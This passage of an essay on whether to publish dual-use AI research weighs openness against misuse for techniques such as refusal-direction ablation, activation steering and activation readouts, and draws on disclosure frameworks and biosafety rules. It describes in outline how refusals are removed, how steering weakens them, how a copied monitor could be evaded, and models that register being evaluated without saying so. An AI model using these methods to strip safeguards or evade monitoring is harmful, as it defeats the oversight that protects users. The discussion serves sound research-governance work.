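Most of the studies released their code publicly, and only DangerLens put its raw results under controlled access. The closest parallel is the unlearning study by Che, Casper and colleagues, where the UK AI Security Institute's prompt attacks were kept secret, though that secrecy also prevented the team from adjusting its methods to the attacks.

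The three ethics statements give reasons for publishing or withholding, but none reports a test of the risk it describes. Such a test might compare how well people complete a harmless substitute task with and without the released material, or compare a new technique with the older ones attackers already have.

The published record will tend to show more of the benefits of openness than of the harms, because safety researchers cite the work they reuse, while people who misuse it have good reason not to. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the LatentQA training data to train their own tools to answer questions about activations, and Yang and colleagues built DangerLens on the Jacobian lens within months of its publication.

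## How dual-use research of this kind should be handled

Research is dual-use when its results can serve both protective and harmful purposes. Refusal-direction ablation, for example, can help an auditor find out what a refusing model is able to say, but it can also help someone else get harmful answers. So far, researchers have mostly decided for themselves what to release. Scholars of information hazards have proposed more systematic ways to decide, and researchers in computer security and biology have dealt with the problem for longer.

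### A test for disclosure

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, analysed when publishing research increases misuse and when it reduces it. Most of their framework fits into three questions:

- Would attackers have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or by learning it from each other?
- Can they understand and apply it, given everything else they would need?
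- Can defenders use it to build a protection that works, and persuade people to adopt it?

Publication makes the most difference to people who can apply a technique but could not have discovered it. Suppose 1,000 people want to remove a model's refusals. Fifty could work out a method alone, 150 would need a paper, 300 would need finished code, and 500 would need a ready-made model. A paper then helps 150 people, a paper with code helps 450, and a modified model helps 950. These made-up numbers illustrate why Shevlane and Dafoe recommend assessing each form of release separately, from basic results through code and trained models to easy-to-use tools.

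Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude two arguments that researchers sometimes make for publishing: that another team would soon publish the same thing, and that a paper adds little to existing work. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Their framework covers only misuse, so a publication that increases misuse could still be worthwhile for its scientific or economic benefits.

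*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) helps identify which part of a study is dangerous. An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the details. He also describes attention hazards, which come from pointing out an especially effective option, even if it is already public.

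Correct weapons instructions written by a model would be a data hazard. The discovery that deleting one direction from a model's activations removes refusals is an idea hazard, and a ranking of elicitation techniques by success rate could be an attention hazard. Invented instructions don't meet the definition of an information hazard because they are false, though they can cause harm in other ways.

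Bostrom also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire by signalling that an idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A standing rule that covers all harmful outputs would probably attract less interest than an announcement that one result is too dangerous to share.

### The comparison with software vulnerabilities

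Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this tends to help defenders. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully fixes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own, so secrecy would have protected people only temporarily.

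AI researchers have borrowed this reasoning. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 and called the policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University then built and published a copy to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe think that the comparison with software is often misleading, because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which are harder to change than code. They tentatively conclude that publication will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases.

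How well a developer can respond to a technique that recovers suppressed content depends on who holds the model's weights. The developer of a closed model can retrain it or add a filter, and every user gets the change at once. People who downloaded an open-weight model still have the old version, so its developer can only improve the next release.

Another of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples is therefore a closer match. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Even locks are an easier case than open weights, because a building's owner wants the fix, while someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to switch to a safer version.

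Defenders can still leave dangerous material out of the next model's training data, decide against releasing its weights, or make the harmful act itself more difficult. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. These protections also have gaps. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the US government's screening system covers only federally funded science and calls on Congress to extend it.

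### What openness gives auditors

The first argument for openness is that auditors can learn less than before from what models write. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which adds to the evidence from Claude Mythos 5.2. Companies already rely to some extent on readouts of models' activations. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited it with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these revealed cases where Claude's activations represented it as being evaluated but its output did not mention this.

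According to Lindsey, by December 2026 Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This deployment is the clearest evidence that readouts can be used for protection outside the laboratory.

However, a company can monitor its own models without publishing its tools. Someone who favors restraint could agree that auditors need the techniques but share them only with auditors. The argument against this restriction is that tools improve when many people use them. In *should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, an online discussion among AI safety researchers, one participant quotes a comparison with cars and programming libraries, which became useful through thousands of small changes. Another participant, James Payor, thinks that people overestimate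 the benefits of publishing compared with sharing work in a small group.

The development of the Jacobian lens offers some support for publishing such techniques openly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that filters out noisy data and more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. It uses an idea from the R-lens, another published variant. They released their code, the fitted lenses and a public demonstration, so others can improve the method further.

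Much of the online discussion was about a different danger, that understanding models better would speed up the development of more powerful ones. One participant argued that aligning AI and strengthening it require largely the same knowledge. A comment listed with *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* replies that no capability gain credited to interpretability research is known to have lasted as models grew, but that a single exception could have a very large effect. Neither argument shows whether a technique helps people misuse existing models.

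### False assurance

A developer might apply an unlearning method, see the model fail a test of hazardous biology, and release the weights. If the method only suppressed the knowledge, the developer has made an irreversible mistake that tampering tests like those of Che and colleagues could have exposed before the release.

Nobody can recall released weights. This is a reason to test hard before release and to publish failures so that other developers don't repeat them, but also a reason to be careful with techniques that work on weights already in circulation.

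Researchers could announce that an unlearning method fails and withhold how they recovered the knowledge. This would warn developers, but nobody else could check the claim, and the developer who sells the method would have a strong incentive to dispute it. Retraining was already a well-known way to recover knowledge when Che and colleagues used it, so keeping their procedure secret would have protected little.

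It may also be impossible to publish only the protective part of a finding. Shone and Dunlap selected individual neurons, the smallest units of a feed-forward block, according to what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than trained classifiers. The same kind of neuron also steered models about as well as trained methods. A list of neurons for detecting harmful content could therefore also be used to make a model produce it.

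### Cheap alternatives and better models

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction," which introduced refusal-direction ablation, defends its publication partly by arguing that retraining could already remove refusals. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule would exclude this argument. The rule seems right when several teams are about to publish similar work, since each could use the others' plans to justify its own. It is less convincing for methods that have been public for years, because no agreement among researchers could make them secret again.

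Even then, the argument is weaker for casual attackers than for determined ones, because casual attackers may have found retraining too much trouble. The number of casual attackers is unknown, as is the share who could do serious harm with a better answer.

The risk from a published technique also grows as models gain more dangerous knowledge. Supporters of openness reply that publication also warns developers, who can design later models to resist the technique. Winninger found that some newer models do resist the deletion of a single direction, but was also developing a way to find several directions at once, so attackers can benefit from later research too.

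On balance, the case for openness is strongest for findings and evaluation methods, because publishing them warns developers and lets others check the claims. Restraint is most justified for harmful answers and modified models, since these would help the most people do harm and defenders could learn nearly as much from a summary.

### Applying the test to each technique

The four techniques pose different risks. The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on the experiments with each technique, since few of those experiments measured usefulness to an attacker.

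| Technique | Access needed | Skill needed | Use to an attacker | Use to a defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readouts | Activations | Low with public tools | Low | High |
| Layer contrast | Word probabilities from intermediate layers | Low | None shown so far | Low |
| Activation steering | A way to change activations | Moderate | Uneven | Moderate |
| Refusal-direction ablation | A way to change activations or weights | Moderate, or low with a ready-made modified model | Potentially high | Moderate |

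Researchers should normally publish readout methods. Defenders use their output for audits and monitoring, while an attacker gains little from a list of words such as "phishing" or from a description that gets the theme right but the details wrong. Before releasing a trained readout that writes sentences, its developers should test whether it answers harmful requests that the original model refuses.

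Releasing a working monitor also calls for more caution than publishing the method behind it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model built to generate fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. When its developers used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of a company's monitor could likewise try disguised requests until one passed. Anthropic can explain how its monitors work without releasing them.

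There is no good reason to restrict layer contrast at present. DoLa left refusal rates roughly unchanged or raised them slightly, and later tests cast doubt on how much it improves factual answers. That would change if someone showed that contrasting layers made harmful answers more accurate in a model that already complies with harmful requests. Researchers could test this with difficult but harmless technical questions.

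An attacker who can run an open-weight model can steer its activations with little effort. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, notes that steering leaves the weights unchanged and that a user can switch it on and off while the model is running. Morise trained a sparse autoencoder for a Llama model but used a publicly available one for a Gemma model, which shows that released tools can save later users work.

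Developers need to know that vectors for harmless traits can weaken refusals, because otherwise they may release unsafe products by accident. Publishing that general finding gives attackers little, since random vectors had low success rates and most trait vectors had small effects. But publishing a collection of vectors selected for defeating refusals would help attackers directly, and developers could learn the same lesson from average results.

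Refusal-direction ablation has the greatest potential for misuse if the model has accurate knowledge. One skilled person can alter a model's weights and share the result with many people who could not have done it themselves. Auditors also benefit, particularly when they study open-weight models whose developers offer no version without refusals. Developers gain less because they can directly test a version of their own model without refusals.

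The basic method has been public since 2024, so withholding it now would achieve very little. Researchers still have to decide whether to release new modified models, the answers those models give, and improvements that make the method work on resistant models. Before publishing an improvement, they should at least check whether it does more than ordinary retraining.

### Harmless stand-ins and withheld outputs

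Researchers can avoid many of these decisions by studying harmless stand-ins, such as planted secrets, censored history and general-knowledge facts, because they can then publish prompts, answers and scores in full. This removes the data hazard but leaves the idea hazard, because a technique developed on Chinese history may also work on weapons questions. Results on stand-ins can also be misleading, because a technique that recovers planted secrets may fail on censored facts.

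A stand-in for a dangerous task should resemble it in the ways that affect whether elicitation succeeds. If the concern is a long technical procedure, a harmless procedure with many steps is more informative than a one-word secret. Because the stand-in is harmless, experts can grade the output openly and other teams can repeat the experiment.

When a study needs real harmful requests, withholding the answers is usually an easy choice, because the answers are the part most likely to help an attacker and most readers need only the scores. However, outsiders then can't check the scoring. Researchers could partly address this by letting a few independent experts grade a sample under controlled access and publishing the level of agreement.

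The same reasoning applies to modified models, unless comparable ones are already public. Teams should compare a new model with the most capable one that attackers can already get, since removing refusals from a stronger model may create a risk that earlier releases did not.

### Telling developers first and releasing in stages

Privately reporting a weakness in a closed model works much as it does in computer security. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways around its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic compared this system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to match or exceed the combined findings of all participants, and Anthropic recorded that goal as met in October.

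Automated testing of this kind makes a single outside report less valuable to the developer, although independent reports still provide a check on the developer's assessment. The bounties are also for prompts that get past filters, which a developer can block soon after receiving a report, whereas there is no equivalent fix for a method of altering open weights.

Advance notice to an open-weight developer is useful mainly if another release is coming. The developer could then test the next model against the technique, make the model more resistant, or keep its weights private. Delaying publication by a period tied to that release would make more sense than the month or so that is common for software flaws. But a general technique affects many developers, so a researcher would have to notify a large group, which would make the technique harder to keep secret.

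Staged release has a similar weakness. It only postpones the harm unless researchers and developers use the time between stages to measure misuse or prepare a defence. Its value also depends on how hard the withheld part is to reproduce. Ablation amounts to a short formula, so withholding the code offers little protection if the paper explains the formula. Withholding a trained tool means each person who wants one has to train their own, but readouts are easy enough to train that this would deter only casual users.

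### Vetted access and published defences

If developers give auditors controlled access to closed models, the auditors can use risky techniques without making those techniques available to everyone. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced plans to host independent evaluators from several organisations. The evaluators would have access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams, and would verify safety practices and report incidents. This arrangement would go well beyond the six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices that followed the attack on Hugging Face.

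The value of such an arrangement depends on its terms. A developer that chooses the evaluators, limits their questions and approves their reports can keep awkward findings private. Evaluators should be free to publish their conclusions even when the details have to stay private. Vetting also tends to favour established organisations over students and small groups, who have done some of their most useful work on open-weight models. Vetting can't protect those models, because anyone can already inspect them.

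Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers can make a release favour defenders more by putting extra effort into protective tools and publishing them. This is good practice when the defence works against the attack in the same paper. For steering, researchers could publish a method for removing the part of a vector that weakens refusals, which product developers could use immediately.

A defence against ablation or retraining can protect only models that developers have not yet released. Many proposed defences, including circuit-breaking, have failed when other teams tested them with stronger attacks. A paper that presents a weak defence as a solution to the attack it describes could falsely reassure readers, so researchers should test the defence against attacks it was not designed to stop before citing it as a reason to publish.

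### Biology rules as a model

The US government takes a more restrictive approach to dangerous biology. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* describes a July 2026 policy on experiments that give pathogens dangerous new properties. The policy ends federal support for the experiments of this kind that the government considers dangerous, and implementation was planned for mid-November. A government board is to review proposals that might fall into this category and advise the agency that would fund them. Researchers must also keep evaluating their own projects for such risks as they work.

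The policy applies much earlier than AI researchers' decisions about publication. If a board stops an experiment before it begins, nobody has to keep its result secret. But the board must judge a result that doesn't exist yet, and a ban also prevents any protective use. ASM, a society for microbiologists, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help detect and treat disease.

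Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that vague wording in the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). 虎嗅网's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) gives more detail. The policy lists seven prohibited types of research and appears to cover all pathogens, whereas earlier rules covered particular ones. Violators can lose federal funding and eligibility for new life-science grants for five years. Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter oversight, said the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict in practice.

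A similarly broad AI rule might prohibit any experiment that could make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. It would cover far more than attacks. For example, researchers found that steering models to produce JSON and retraining them on ordinary instructions both weakened refusals, and they could not have known how large the effect was without running the experiments. The rule would therefore discourage some of the work that shows developers how their products become unsafe.

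NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft biosafety policy from the US government's main funder of medical research, offers a narrower model. The policy would extend oversight to all biohazards, reduce paperwork for low-risk work, and strengthen the committees that review research at each institution. A similar policy for AI could let most interpretability research proceed without review, while a committee reviewed in advance any project that planned to remove refusals from a highly capable model or have experts verify harmful answers. Those projects come closest to producing something an attacker could use directly, and researchers can usually identify them beforehand.

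Enforcement would be harder than in biology. The US pathogen policy currently covers only federally funded research, although a working group is due to explore rules for private work. Private companies build the leading AI models and develop many of the tools for interpreting them. A person with a downloaded model needs no grant or specialised laboratory. Conditions on public grants would therefore cover many university teams but miss most of the people who could misuse their results.
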